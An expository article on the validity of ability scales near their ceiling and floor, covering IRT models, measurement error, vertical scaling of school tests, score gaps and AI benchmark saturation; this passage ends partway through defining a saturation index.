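# Validity of ability scales at their ceiling and floor

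## How an ability scale is built and what happens at its ends

An ability scale places test-takers and tasks on one line, using the same units for a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty. Education authorities use such scales to follow pupils from grade to grade, and AI researchers have begun to build them for language models. The positions come from a record of who passed which task, and this record is most informative where test-takers pass some tasks and fail others. Because test-takers near the top pass almost everything and those near the bottom fail almost everything, the record contains less information about their positions, and the estimates come to depend on assumptions.

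Two test-takers who both score 100% may differ widely in ability. One may have only just managed the hardest question, while the other could have answered much harder ones. Their answers are identical, so the test can't be used to tell them apart. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, Wright recalled being puzzled as a schoolboy about whether 100 percent meant that he was smart or that the test was easy: "Sometimes we prayed for easier tests to make us smarter." Two scores of zero are ambiguous in the same way, because a percentage score depends on the questions as well as the person.

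Psychometricians began developing item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, in the 1950s. Ballou (2009) writes in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that IRT was attractive because it offered a score that does not depend on the difficulty of the particular questions or on who else took the test. He adds that the score is independent of question difficulty only if the test is not so easy that the test-taker gets everything right, or so hard that he gets everything wrong.

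### Four response curves

An item is a single question or task. The simplest IRT model gives the chance P that a test-taker passes an item from two numbers, the test-taker's ability θ (theta) and the item's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 98.2% when it is four units higher. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72, which is why psychometricians call the unit a logit, short for log-odds unit. This is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960.

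The two-parameter model adds a slope a, which sets how sharply success rises around the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item with a large slope divides test-takers almost cleanly into those above its difficulty and those below. When the slope is small, the chance of success rises gradually over a long stretch of the scale. Researchers have long disputed whether real items differ enough in slope to need the extra parameter. In *Some Latent Trait Models*, Birnbaum (1968) examined results from 3,805 people on five language tests. The correlation between passing an item and doing well on the whole test varied from item to item about five times as much as sampling error would produce, which suggests that items on an ordinary test do differ in slope. Rasch's followers tend to respond by choosing items with similar slopes.

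Multiple-choice questions call for a third parameter, because even a test-taker who knows nothing will sometimes pick the right option. The three-parameter model gives the curve a lower limit c, for instance 0.25 with four options:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A fourth variant also gives it an upper limit d below 1:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An upper limit suits an item that even the most able test-takers sometimes fail, through a careless slip or because the official answer is wrong. A related model of discrete skills also has an upper limit, because it includes a "slip probability", the chance of failing an item despite having every skill it requires. Jo and Wilson (2026) describe this probability in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation. In all four curves, the difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between its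 lowest and highest possible values.

The limits c and d are hard to estimate because only test-takers far below an item's difficulty provide information about c, and only those far above it provide information about d. Wright (2013), in *A Critique of 3PL IRT Estimation*, went further and argued that guessing cannot be estimated as a lower limit of an item's curve and does not need to be. That objection concerns estimation, though, and test-takers will guess whether or not the model has a parameter for it.

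Combining the curves for single items into a model of a whole test requires the further assumption that, among people of the same ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. The chance of a complete set of answers is then the product of the chances of the separate answers.

### How precise a score is

An item helps to locate a test-taker if its expected score changes noticeably with ability and if luck does not swamp that change. Write P′ for the steepness of the curve at a given ability. The score on the item is 0 or 1, and it scatters around P with variance P(1 − P). Birnbaum defines information as the squared steepness of the expected score divided by its variance, which for one item comes to:

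I = (P′)² / (P(1 − P))

For the two-parameter curve, calculus gives P′ = aP(1 − P). Put that into the formula, cancel, and what remains is:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Because the answers are independent at a given ability, the test's information is the sum of the items' information. The standard error, the typical distance between estimated and true ability, is one over the square root of that sum.

Consider a test of 100 identical items with slope 1. For a test-taker whose ability equals the items' difficulty, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 0.5. Each item contributes 0.25 to the test's information, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.20. For a test-taker four units higher, P is 0.982 and each item contributes only 0.0177, so the total falls to 1.77 and the standard error rises to about 0.75. Reducing this test-taker's standard error to 0.20 would take about 1,400 of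 these items, or 100 items that were four units harder.

The loss is easy to see in raw scores. One more unit of ability adds about 24 correct answers near the middle of this test, but only about one between four and five units above the items' difficulty.

Guessing further increases the standard error at the low end of the scale, as do slips at the high end. The table below gives the standard error for the same 100 items, first with no limits on the curve, then with a lower limit of 25%, then with an upper limit of 95%.

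| Ability minus difficulty | No limits | Lower limit 25% | Upper limit 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.75 | 3.33 | 0.77 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| +2 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| +4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.49 |

At the floor of a multiple-choice test, nearly all correct answers are lucky guesses, and the measurement error is more than four times what it would be without guessing. If the chance of a correct answer is capped at 95%, the measurement error at the ceiling doubles, because most wrong answers there have nothing to do with ability.

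Even these figures make measurement at the ends of the scale look more precise than it is. They are calculated as if the item parameters were known, using an approximation that improves as the number of informative items grows. A test-taker four units above the items' difficulty has a 16% chance of getting all 100 right, and the standard estimation method gives no finite ability estimate for a perfect score.

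### Perfect and zero scores

The standard method, maximum likelihood, looks for the ability that would have made the observed answers most probable. For a perfect score, the probability of the answers is the product of all the P's, each of which keeps rising with ability. In the 100-item example, the product is 0.16 at four units above the items' difficulty, 0.78 at six and 0.97 at eight. It keeps rising toward 1 and never reaches a peak. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, a set of teaching notes, draws the same curve for a test-taker who gets both of two items right and labels it "No maximum!" For a zero score, the curve keeps rising as ability decreases.

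When the curve has an upper limit below 100% or a lower limit above 0%, imperfect scores can also lack a finite ability estimate. If the 100 items are identical, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which P equals the observed share of correct answers. A curve with an upper limit of 95% never reaches 95% at any finite ability, so scores of 95 or more have no finite estimate. With a guessing rate of 25%, scores of 25 or less have no finite estimate either.

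Weighting the items does not separate test-takers with perfect scores either. In the two-parameter model, a test-taker's estimate depends on the sum of the slopes of the items passed, so two people who each answer 60 of 100 items correctly can receive different ability estimates if they passed different items. Jo and Wilson make this point about AI models with equal accuracy. But everyone who answers all 100 correctly has passed the same items and therefore receives the same estimate.

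One option is to leave such test-takers out. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer analysed records of 490 released prisoners on nine yes-or-no items and set aside the eight people with perfect scores. This is defensible for studying the items but poor practice for comparing groups, because it removes the strongest members of the stronger group.

The other option is to add an assumption that doesn't come from the answers, such as that abilities follow a bell curve centred on the items' difficulty. This assumption, called a prior, keeps the estimate for a perfect score finite, and a wider bell gives a higher estimate. For a perfect score on the 100 items, the most probable ability is 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1, 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and 5.2 with a standard deviation of 3. The prior also determines the gap between the estimates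 for 99 and 100 right, which is about 0.2 units with a standard deviation of 1 and almost a whole unit with a standard deviation of 3. Some programs subtract a penalty from the fit that grows with the square of the ability's distance from the centre. This gives the same most probable ability as a bell-curve prior, with a heavier penalty corresponding to a narrower bell.

Rasch practitioners have simpler fixes. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight and traces them all to the belief that nobody would have given this person the test unless it was roughly suitable, so a perfect scorer is probably only a little beyond its range. The easiest is to treat a perfect score as slightly less than perfect. Users of Winsteps, a Rasch scoring program, are told to subtract 0.3 points and to change the amount if the extreme results look too far out or too bunched up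 (manual page *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*). On the 100-item test, somebody with 99 right has an estimated ability of 4.6. For a perfect score, the estimate is 5.3 after subtracting 0.5 points, 5.8 after subtracting 0.3 and 6.0 after subtracting 0.25.

A more principled method, by the psychometrician Thomas Warm, corrects a known bias of maximum likelihood without anyone picking the adjustment by eye. Partchev, in *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability*, notes that the method's estimates stay finite for all-right and all-wrong answers. In this example it also gives 5.3. It uses no more data than the other methods, and like them it gives the two perfect scorers from the opening the same value.

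### What the units mean

The zero and unit of an IRT scale are both arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so every predicted chance of success stays the same. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the zero and unit by convention, often by giving some reference group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readers need to know the convention to interpret an ability of 4.

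Differences in zero and unit are harmless. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in both, but they agree on whether one rise in temperature was twice another. A scale on which such comparisons hold has the interval property, meaning that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in ability. Claims about the pace of progress require this property, but psychometricians have never agreed on whether IRT scales have it.

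Frederic Lord, one of the founders of IRT, gave the doubters their best-known example. Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, had noticed in six sets of test data that harder items tended to have steeper slopes. He regarded this as an unpleasant complication and showed that a suitable relabelling of the ability scale could remove it. Ballou reproduces the formula. Up to a choice of unit, the new ability ω is

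ω = −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

The new label, ω, rises whenever the old label, θ, does, so nobody changes rank. If the analyst redraws each item's response curve against ω, every test-taker keeps the same chance of passing every item, so the two versions make the same predictions and fit any data equally well. But the distances between abilities change. The step from θ = 2 to θ = 3 is twice as long on Lord's ω scale as the step from 0 to 1, and nearly five times as long as the step from −3 to −2. Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the old scale to the new one, and his argument works for any increasing function. Rescaling also affects precision, because stretching a region of the scale stretches its standard errors. On the ω scale, the 100-item test is about 14 times less precise at four units above the items' difficulty than at the difficulty itself, compared with less than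 4 times on the θ scale.

The Rasch tradition has used two ways of labelling abilities. Wright reported them in logits and told readers who disliked logarithms to undo them. This turns −1 and +1 into about 0.4 and 2.7, so that one student can be said to have seven times the ability of another. The gains from −1 to +1 and from +1 to +3 are equal in logits, but with the logarithms undone, the second is more than seven times the first.

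Birnbaum had already pointed out that an analyst may choose any rising curve for one item, and that this choice defines the scale. The curves of all the other items are then empirical claims that data could contradict. So if a single choice of scale makes every item's curve logistic with the same slope, that is a real discovery.

The Rasch school's defence of equal units builds on this. Perline and colleagues present the Rasch model as a case of additive conjoint measurement, a theory that derives equal units from trade-offs. Suppose Ben is abler than Anna by just enough that his chance of answering a hard item correctly equals her chance on an easier one. The difference in their ability then offsets the difference in the items' difficulty. If Dora's chance on the same hard item equals Carl's on the same easier one, the ability gap between Dora and Carl equals the gap between Ben and Anna.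 Repeating this comparison produces a scale with equal units, provided that the result is the same whichever pair of items is used. Lord's relabelling preserves everybody's order and chances, but equal distances on the new scale no longer correspond to equal trade-offs.

To test the idea, Perline and colleagues ran the prisoners' records through a program that did not assume a logistic curve and searched for whatever increasing transformation made the data most nearly additive. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.997 with the Rasch estimates. The match is impressive, but with only nine items it depends on the spacing of just eight score groups. The data fit the Rasch model less well on a stricter check. For six of the nine items, the estimated difficulty differed between high and low scorers, when under the model it should be the same for both.

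Ballou accepts the logic of the defence. In his view, Lord's argument wrongly assumes that order is the only information in the data worth keeping. He also thinks that a modified version of the theory covers the two-parameter model, which stricter Rasch followers deny. But he doubts how well the theory can be tested. It concerns true chances of success, while a test records only one right or wrong answer per person and item, so the data have little power to reveal a violation. Test makers also discard items that fail to fit, so the good fit of the remaining items is weaker evidence.

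In his parable of a factory, a measurement theorist rates workers from the output of each worker-machine pair and gets an equal-unit scale of productivity. An engineer with a stopwatch rates them by the share of time they spend working and gets a different equal-unit scale. The first scale is the logarithm of the second. Both are correct, but they measure different properties. On an IRT scale, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability for a very hard item as for a very easy one of equal slope. Someone who thinks of ability in terms of months of study may find that absurd, and no test data would settle the disagreement.

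The defence is also weaker at the ends of a scale, because the trade-offs disappear there. To compare two very able people, the analyst needs an item hard enough to bring the abler person's chance of passing down to the other's. In the prisoners' data, all 47 people with a score of 8 passed the same six items, so for this group the six items provided no more information than one would have. Lord's relabelling also stretches the top of the scale most, so the choice of labels has its largest effect where the data can do least to justify it.

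### Joining two tests

Adding harder items can fix a ceiling, and adding easier ones can fix a floor. But new items make a new test, so psychometricians have to put its scores on the old scale. They call this linking, and there are two designs for it.

In the first design, the tests share questions. Suppose two groups take different tests with ten questions in common, and each analysis sets its own group's average ability to zero. If the common questions have an average difficulty of −0.5 in group A's analysis and +0.7 in group B's, group B must be 1.2 units less able on average, because the questions are the same. Subtracting 1.2 from everything in B's analysis puts it on A's scale. If the units also differ, comparing the spread of the common questions' difficulties in the two analyses shows by how much. Ballou describes school tests that are linked across neighbouring grades in this way.

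The second design links tests through shared test-takers. Wright took 976 law students' answers to 48 reading questions and split the questions into a test of the 24 easiest and a test of the 24 hardest. The students averaged 17.2 right on the easy test and 10.4 on the hard one. After conversion to a common scale, their average abilities were 0.46 and 0.40, and the differences between each student's two estimates were about as large as measurement error would produce. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links AI benchmarks in the same way, through models with results on several benchmarks.

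Both designs need shared questions that some people in each group pass and others fail, or shared test-takers who get some questions right and some wrong on each test. If everyone in group A passes a shared question, its difficulty on A's scale has no finite estimate, for the same reason that a perfect scorer's ability has none, so the question can't link the tests. If a shared test-taker gets everything right on the easy test and everything wrong on the hard one, the results show that the hard test is harder, but not by how much. Where tests form a chain, the error of every link also adds to the total.

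In another demonstration, Wright calibrated the 48 questions twice, once from the 325 weakest students, who all scored 23 or lower, and once from the 303 strongest, who all scored 33 or higher. The two conversion tables nearly coincided. Each covered scores from 1 to 47, far beyond the range its own group had achieved, but had no entry for 0 or 48. Wright used the model to estimate the rest, which worked well on this test because both groups had answered the same questions with mixed success.

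### Whether the number means what its name claims

We have so far assumed that there is one ability to measure. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is said to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick gave the idea its modern form in a 1989 handbook chapter, "Validity". He treated validity as a judgment about the inferences and actions based on a score, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. He also named two persistent threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the ability, as a writing test without any writing does, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the ability, as when the wording of a mathematics test confuses weak readers.

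The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional associations publish jointly, take the same position. The 2014 edition sorts the evidence into five kinds: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, how the items relate to one another, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the test.

Jo and Wilson apply the argument to AI. They argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability that assumes a theory of what capability is, and that most evaluations leave this theory unstated. They add that IRT treats a test-taker's deviations from the curve as random noise, while an AI model's results can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question or the model's settings.

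Messick's second threat grows toward the ends of a scale even if the test doesn't change. In the middle, a few faulty answer keys or lucky guesses have little effect because many other successes and failures reflect ability. At the ceiling, faulty keys may account for most of the remaining failures, and at the floor, guesses may account for most of the successes.

### Four kinds of failure

Lost precision is the easiest problem to detect at the ends of a scale, because it shows up in a correctly computed standard error. It is also the easiest to repair. Adding items of the right difficulty restores precision, if test developers can write them and link them to the old ones.

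A scale can have unequal units even if it ranks test-takers perfectly and has a small standard error throughout. A one-unit gain at the top may then be a larger or smaller achievement than a one-unit gain in the middle. This doesn't affect rankings, but it does affect claims that one group improved twice as much as another or that progress has sped up. Such claims are justified only if whoever makes them can say in what respect the units are equal and show that they are equal in the relevant part of the scale.

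A scale may also measure something different at its higher levels. The psychometrician Wendy Yen, whom Ballou quotes, described a child who learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another day, and the meaning of groups of letters later on. She asked how such changes could lie so many units apart on a single trait. Writing harder items to remedy lost precision can cause this problem, because items are often made harder by requiring a different skill.

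Finally, scores can stop predicting outcomes such as later grades or job performance. Sometimes this follows from lost precision, since identical scores can't predict differences in outcomes. But it can also happen on a scale that distinguishes precisely among its best test-takers, if the differences it measures don't matter outside the test. Analyzing the test answers alone can't reveal this problem. Detecting it requires outcome data from test-takers at the top and bottom of the scale, because a correlation found in the middle may not hold there.

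## School tests: joining grades and testing above grade level

American schools give each grade its own tests, because a test that suits eight-year-olds would put most thirteen-year-olds at its ceiling. Separate tests don't directly measure how much a pupil learns from one year to the next. Vertical scaling tries to solve this problem by putting the tests for successive grades on one scale. The idea is more than a century old. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes how Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon's intelligence test of 1905 arranged tasks for children aged 3 to 13 in order of difficulty. Louis Thurstone later placed its questions on one continuous scale and found them "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges".

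Demand for vertical scales grew after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which required every state to test reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8. According to Tong and Kolen's *Scaling* (2010), a good vertical scale would let a teacher say that a pupil grew more from third to fourth grade than from seventh to eighth. That claim compares distances on the scale, so it requires the interval property as well as accurate links between the grades.

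### A chain of grades

Many state scales start from one base grade and link the other grades to it through questions shared by the tests for adjacent grades. If the base is fifth grade, questions shared by the fifth- and sixth-grade tests link sixth grade to the scale, and questions shared by the sixth- and seventh-grade tests then link seventh. The grades below fifth are linked the same way, working downward.

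The chain has to go grade by grade because neighbouring grades have studied much of the same material, so many questions are neither too hard for one nor too easy for the other. Few questions suit two distant grades. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) shows how far apart kindergarten and third-grade reading scores were for 11,414 children in a national survey. About 95% of the children entering kindergarten, at around age five, scored below the lowest score that anyone received at the end of third grade. Only two of them scored above the third-grade average.

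Every link in the chain has its own error. Suppose a scale covers grades 2 to 8, which takes six links, and each link has a standard error of 0.05 on the ability scale. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and their squares add up:

√(6 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.12

If all six lean the same way, nothing cancels and the total is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. In between, with a correlation ρ between the errors of any two links, n links with standard error s give a total of:

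s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the total for six links to 0.17. If pupils in the upper grades gained 0.3 units a year, an error of 0.30 would equal a year's growth.

Testing four times as many pupils would halve the random error in each link between grades, but it would not reduce a bias that all the links share. One likely source of such bias is the choice of shared questions. Tong and Kolen describe a disagreement over whether to take these questions from both grades or only one. Some developers object to testing younger pupils on material they haven't been taught, while others argue that questions from one grade represent the subject badly. A developer usually applies the same rule to every link, so any bias it causes could affect them all.

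Measured growth also depends on the curriculum. If schools teach division in third and fourth grade, pupils will show more growth on division questions in those years than in fifth and sixth. Growth measured on the material of two neighbouring grades can therefore differ from growth across the whole subject, and neither definition is wrong. Moses quotes the psychometrician Wendy Yen, who called the result a "ruler that bends".

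Repeating old questions can expose error that builds up across a chain of linked tests. Moses describes studies of the SAT, a college entrance test, in which researchers gave an old version again and compared the result with the one implied by the chain of later versions. Other researchers linked each new version to two or three old ones instead of one. A vertical scale could also include extra links between grades two years apart, though fewer questions would be useful for these.

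Another design avoids the chain by giving pupils in every grade the same special test, covering the whole subject, in addition to their own grade's test. The Iowa Tests of Basic Skills use this method. It puts all grades in order on a single test, but many questions are far too hard for the youngest pupils, and many are far too easy for the oldest. The design therefore replaces linking error with imprecision at the floor and ceiling.

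The Iowa developers also decide in advance how growth should look, assigning each grade's median a value so that yearly growth slows and the spread of scores widens as pupils get older. Tong and Kolen consider this a legitimate way to build a scale that reflects a theory of learning. But the scale can't then be used as evidence that learning slows, because the developers assumed this when they built it.

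### Why scores seemed to bunch together

In the 1980s, several scales built with IRT showed smaller standard deviations of scores in higher grades, which psychometricians named scale shrinkage. Taken literally, it meant that weaker pupils learned faster than stronger ones. H. D. Hoover drew attention to the problem in 1984, and it was awkward because scales built by older methods did not show shrinkage. Yen replied in 1986 that choosing a scale requires explicit reasons and that, in words Tong and Kolen quote, "appealing to common sense is no guarantee of unanimity of opinion".

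Lord's relabelling argument implies that test answers alone can't settle whether the spread truly narrows. But Camilli (1988), in *Scale Shrinkage and the Estimation of Latent Distribution Parameters*, examined why the spread of IRT scores fell between autumn and spring of the same school year, and concluded that in some situations shrinkage is predictable even when a test measures only one ability. The shrinkage depends largely on how well the difficulty of the questions matches the ability of the pupils. As the match worsens, biased estimates, measurement error and pupils for whom no estimate can be computed distort the scale.

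Leaving out pupils with perfect scores can make the spread of ability appear to shrink. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both autumn and spring, but by spring the strongest 10% of pupils answer every question correctly. If the analyst leaves them out, the standard deviation of the remaining pupils is about 0.84. The spread appears to have shrunk by about a sixth, although it hasn't changed for the whole group.

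Even when every pupil has an estimate, the trend in spread across grades can depend on how the analyst computes the estimates. Maximum-likelihood estimates include the full measurement error, so they spread further apart when the test is less precise. Estimates that average over a bell-curve prior are pulled toward the centre, and more strongly when the test is less precise. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 in both third and eighth grade, but the standard error of a pupil's score is 0.3 in third grade and 0.6 in eighth. The standard deviation of the maximum-likelihood estimates would rise from 1.04 to 1.17, while that of the estimates using the prior would fall from 0.96 to 0.86.

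Tong and Kolen list Hoover and Yen among those who found shrinkage, but they list *Scale Shrinkage in Vertical Equating* (Camilli, Yamamoto and Wang, 1993) among several studies in which the spread changed irregularly from grade to grade. According to Moses, nobody definitively established why the 1980s scales shrank. The suspected causes were early programs that estimated all abilities and item parameters at once, tests that measured several abilities, and scales that lacked the interval property. He adds that later vertical scales have generally not shrunk, which coincided with better IRT procedures.

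That timing suggests the old programs contributed to shrinkage but doesn't prove it, and the newer procedures did not remove the problem completely. Tong and Kolen's list of studies that found shrinkage includes one from 1995 and two of their own from 2006 and 2007. Moses notes that shrinkage can change how schools rank on their pupils' gains.

### Ceilings and the ranking of teachers

Many American school districts have estimated how much individual teachers contribute to learning. These value-added estimates compare the scores of a teacher's pupils with scores predicted from their earlier results and other characteristics. A ceiling can distort this comparison because a pupil who already has the maximum score can't show improvement.

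The size of the distortion depends on how many pupils have reached the ceiling. If a teacher raises everyone's ability by a small amount, the class's average score rises by that amount multiplied by the share of pupils below the ceiling. In an ordinary class with bell-shaped scores and a ceiling one standard deviation above its average, about 84% of pupils are below the ceiling, so 84% of the teacher's effect appears in the scores. In a class one standard deviation stronger, only half of it does. If the ceiling is instead half a standard deviation below the ordinary class's average, the shares fall to 31% in the ordinary class and 7% in the stronger one, so equally good teachers of the two classes look very different.

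Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, tested how much test ceilings affect estimates of teachers' effects. They imposed artificial ceilings of varying severity on real pupils' scores and compared the resulting estimates with those from the uncapped scores. The estimates hardly changed over a wide range of ceilings. They changed substantially only when the ceilings approached those of minimum-competency tests, which most pupils find easy because they check whether pupils have reached a basic standard.

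This is reassuring for ordinary school tests. If classes have similar mixes of pupils, a moderate ceiling hides a similar share of every teacher's effect and leaves the teachers' ranking almost intact, which may explain this result. It is less reassuring for a teacher whose class consists mostly of top scorers. An artificial ceiling also leaves all scores below the cut-off as precise as before, whereas a test that is really too easy makes some of those scores less precise.

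Scores at the floor also carry some information, although they don't measure how far below the floor a pupil is. Resch and Isenberg (2014), in *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, found in data from a large urban district that pupils who scored at the floor in one year were, on average, at or near the bottom in other years too, so their floor scores weren't just the result of one bad day.

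Value-added estimates would still depend on the test's scale even if the ceiling were removed. Ballou compared conventional estimates with those from a method that uses only the order of scores, and found that the choice of method affected the results.

### How far a gap can grow

The spacing of scores matters even more when researchers ask whether one group is falling behind another. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that the reading gap between black and white American children was modest at the start of kindergarten and widened sharply in the first years of school. Bond and Lang asked how much of this widening depended on the scale.

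The smallest example has four pupils and three skills learned in a fixed order. A pupil scores a, b, c or d for mastering none, one, two or all three skills. At first, the two pupils in one group score a and c, and the two in the other score b and c. A year later each pupil has learned one more skill, so the groups score b and d, and c and d. If the second skill is trivial, so that b and c are almost equal, the gap between the groups' average scores falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If instead the first and third skills are trivial, the gap rises from zero to 1.15. In both cases every pupil makes the same progress through the skills, and the scale keeps the scores in the same order.

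For the real data, Bond and Lang defined the gap as the difference between the average white and black scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. They then searched for the order-preserving scales that made the gap grow least and most. One dataset was the national survey of 11,414 children. The other had about 2,800 scores per grade from the Peabody Individual Achievement Test, taken by children of women in a long-running labour survey.

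| Scale | National survey, kindergarten entry | National survey, third grade | Peabody test, kindergarten | Peabody test, third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Smallest growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Largest growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

On the original scales, the gap grew by about 0.35 standard deviations in both datasets. Alternative scales gave anywhere from 0.05 to 0.64 of growth in the national survey, and anywhere from a decline of 0.18 to growth of 0.58 on the Peabody test. The true limits for the national survey may be wider, because Bond and Lang searched only among smooth curves of a certain form.

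On the Peabody test, the extreme scales have long stretches where extra correct answers barely raise the score, separated by sudden jumps. Bond and Lang admit that this looks unnatural, but point out that a child who moves from recognising words to understanding sentences may really have made such a jump.

They also tried a less arbitrary rule, choosing the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. In the national survey, this raised the correlation between the first and last tests from 0.54 to 0.62. The gap still grew by 0.26, but all the growth came after first grade. On the Peabody test, the gap shrank slightly under the scale that best matched an earlier vocabulary test. That result is less certain because about 18% of the third-graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, and there were no kindergarten data in that range to use in choosing the scale.

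Part of the original pattern came from the floor of the kindergarten test. The lower half of the scores lay within one standard deviation of the median, which limited how large a gap could appear. If white children had received all the highest scores and black children all the lowest, the gap would have been 1.49 standard deviations at entry and 2.23 in third grade. Bond and Lang also calculated that if no child had changed rank, the gap would still have grown by 0.09 to 0.13, purely because the scores were spaced differently in the two grades.

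One finding held on all four scales. The gap at kindergarten entry in the national survey disappeared when Bond and Lang accounted for family circumstances such as income, parental education and the number of children's books at home. Because the scales space scores so differently, this finding doesn't depend on the interval property.

In a follow-up paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) chose the spacing between scores using the amount of education that people eventually completed. The Black-White gap on this scale grew rapidly in the early school years before they corrected for measurement error, but after the correction it was large from the start and roughly constant. Years of education give the units a meaning that correct answers lack, but the choice of outcome still matters. Bond and Lang note in their earlier paper that a scale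 tied to wages differs from one tied to the logarithm of wages.

### Testing above grade level

When a test is too easy for some pupils, researchers can sometimes give them an existing harder test instead of building a new scale. The psychologist Julian Stanley did this in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which he founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He invited children of about 13 who had scored near the ceiling of their grade's tests to take the SAT, which was designed for students about four years older.

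The SAT spread out the scores of these children, whom grade-level tests could barely separate. In their review of the project, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, Lubinski and Benbow (2006) put the start of the top 1% at this age at a mathematics score of about 390, on a scale from 200 to 800. That left more than 400 points for distinguishing among children within that group. A score of 700 or more before age 13 corresponded to roughly the top 1 in 10,000.

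This extra range at the top of the scale made long-term comparisons within the top 1% possible. Benbow (1992) followed 1,996 children from the top 1% for ten years and compared the highest-scoring quarter with the lowest. The higher scorers did significantly better on 34 of 37 measures of achievement in school and university. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) tracked 1,975 participants into their thirties. Differences in SAT mathematics scores within the top 1% predicted who earned a doctorate, obtained a patent or gained tenure at a leading American university.

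Patents and scientific publications are stronger evidence than doctorates. Graduate schools often select students partly by test scores, so a link between the SAT and doctorates may partly reflect a general skill at taking tests. Patent examiners and journal referees don't use SAT scores. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) used both patents and publications as outcomes for 1,586 participants. Among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, the share with at least one patent or publication rose with the mathematics score from age 13, so the score predicted more than how long someone would stay at university.

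The project also avoided some of the problems of vertical scaling. The SAT already had questions of suitable difficulty and a scale established with older students, so Stanley didn't need to link a series of new tests. It is less certain that the SAT measured the same ability in both groups. Most of the children had not yet studied much of the mathematics that the older students had learned in class, and Stanley and Benbow argued that the test therefore relied more on reasoning at 13 than at 17. The link between scores at 13 and adult achievement holds either way, but it doesn't show that equal increases in SAT score reflect equal gains in ability.

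Selection limits how far the findings generalise. Children entered the study because they had done well on earlier tests, heard about the programme and chose to sit a difficult exam, often with their parents' support. Equally able children whose families or schools paid no attention to talent searches are probably missing. Comparing high and low scorers within the study is safer than comparing participants with the general population, but high scorers may still have differed from low scorers in family resources, schooling and ambition.

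The scores could also influence the outcomes they predicted. Stanley's programme encouraged high scorers to take fast-paced mathematics courses, skip grades or enter university early, and some of the later difference in patents and publications may be due to those opportunities. The researchers could not fully separate the effects of the opportunities from those of ability, because nobody had assigned the opportunities at random among children with the same score.

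## AI benchmarks near the maximum score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best language models score so close to the highest attainable mark that the remaining differences between them are too small to measure reliably. Julian Stanley could give the SAT to pupils who found the tests for their grade too easy, but AI researchers often have no harder test ready when a benchmark becomes saturated.

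Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, estimated how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that five large AI developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, added widely cited ones, and filled gaps with a few others, such as multilingual tests. They dropped any benchmark that used images, had unclear scoring or lacked up-to-date results. This left 60 benchmarks, the oldest in use for nine and a half years.

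Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans toward popular tests. They also required recent results, which probably excluded some benchmarks that developers had stopped using because every new model did well on them.

### Saturation, stagnation and a disputable index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. They call it stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling. For example, if the top five models all score about 30%, a model built on a new method may eventually score much higher.

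To put a number on this, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap's standard error. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores as fractions, and m for the number of items that enter the calculation:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

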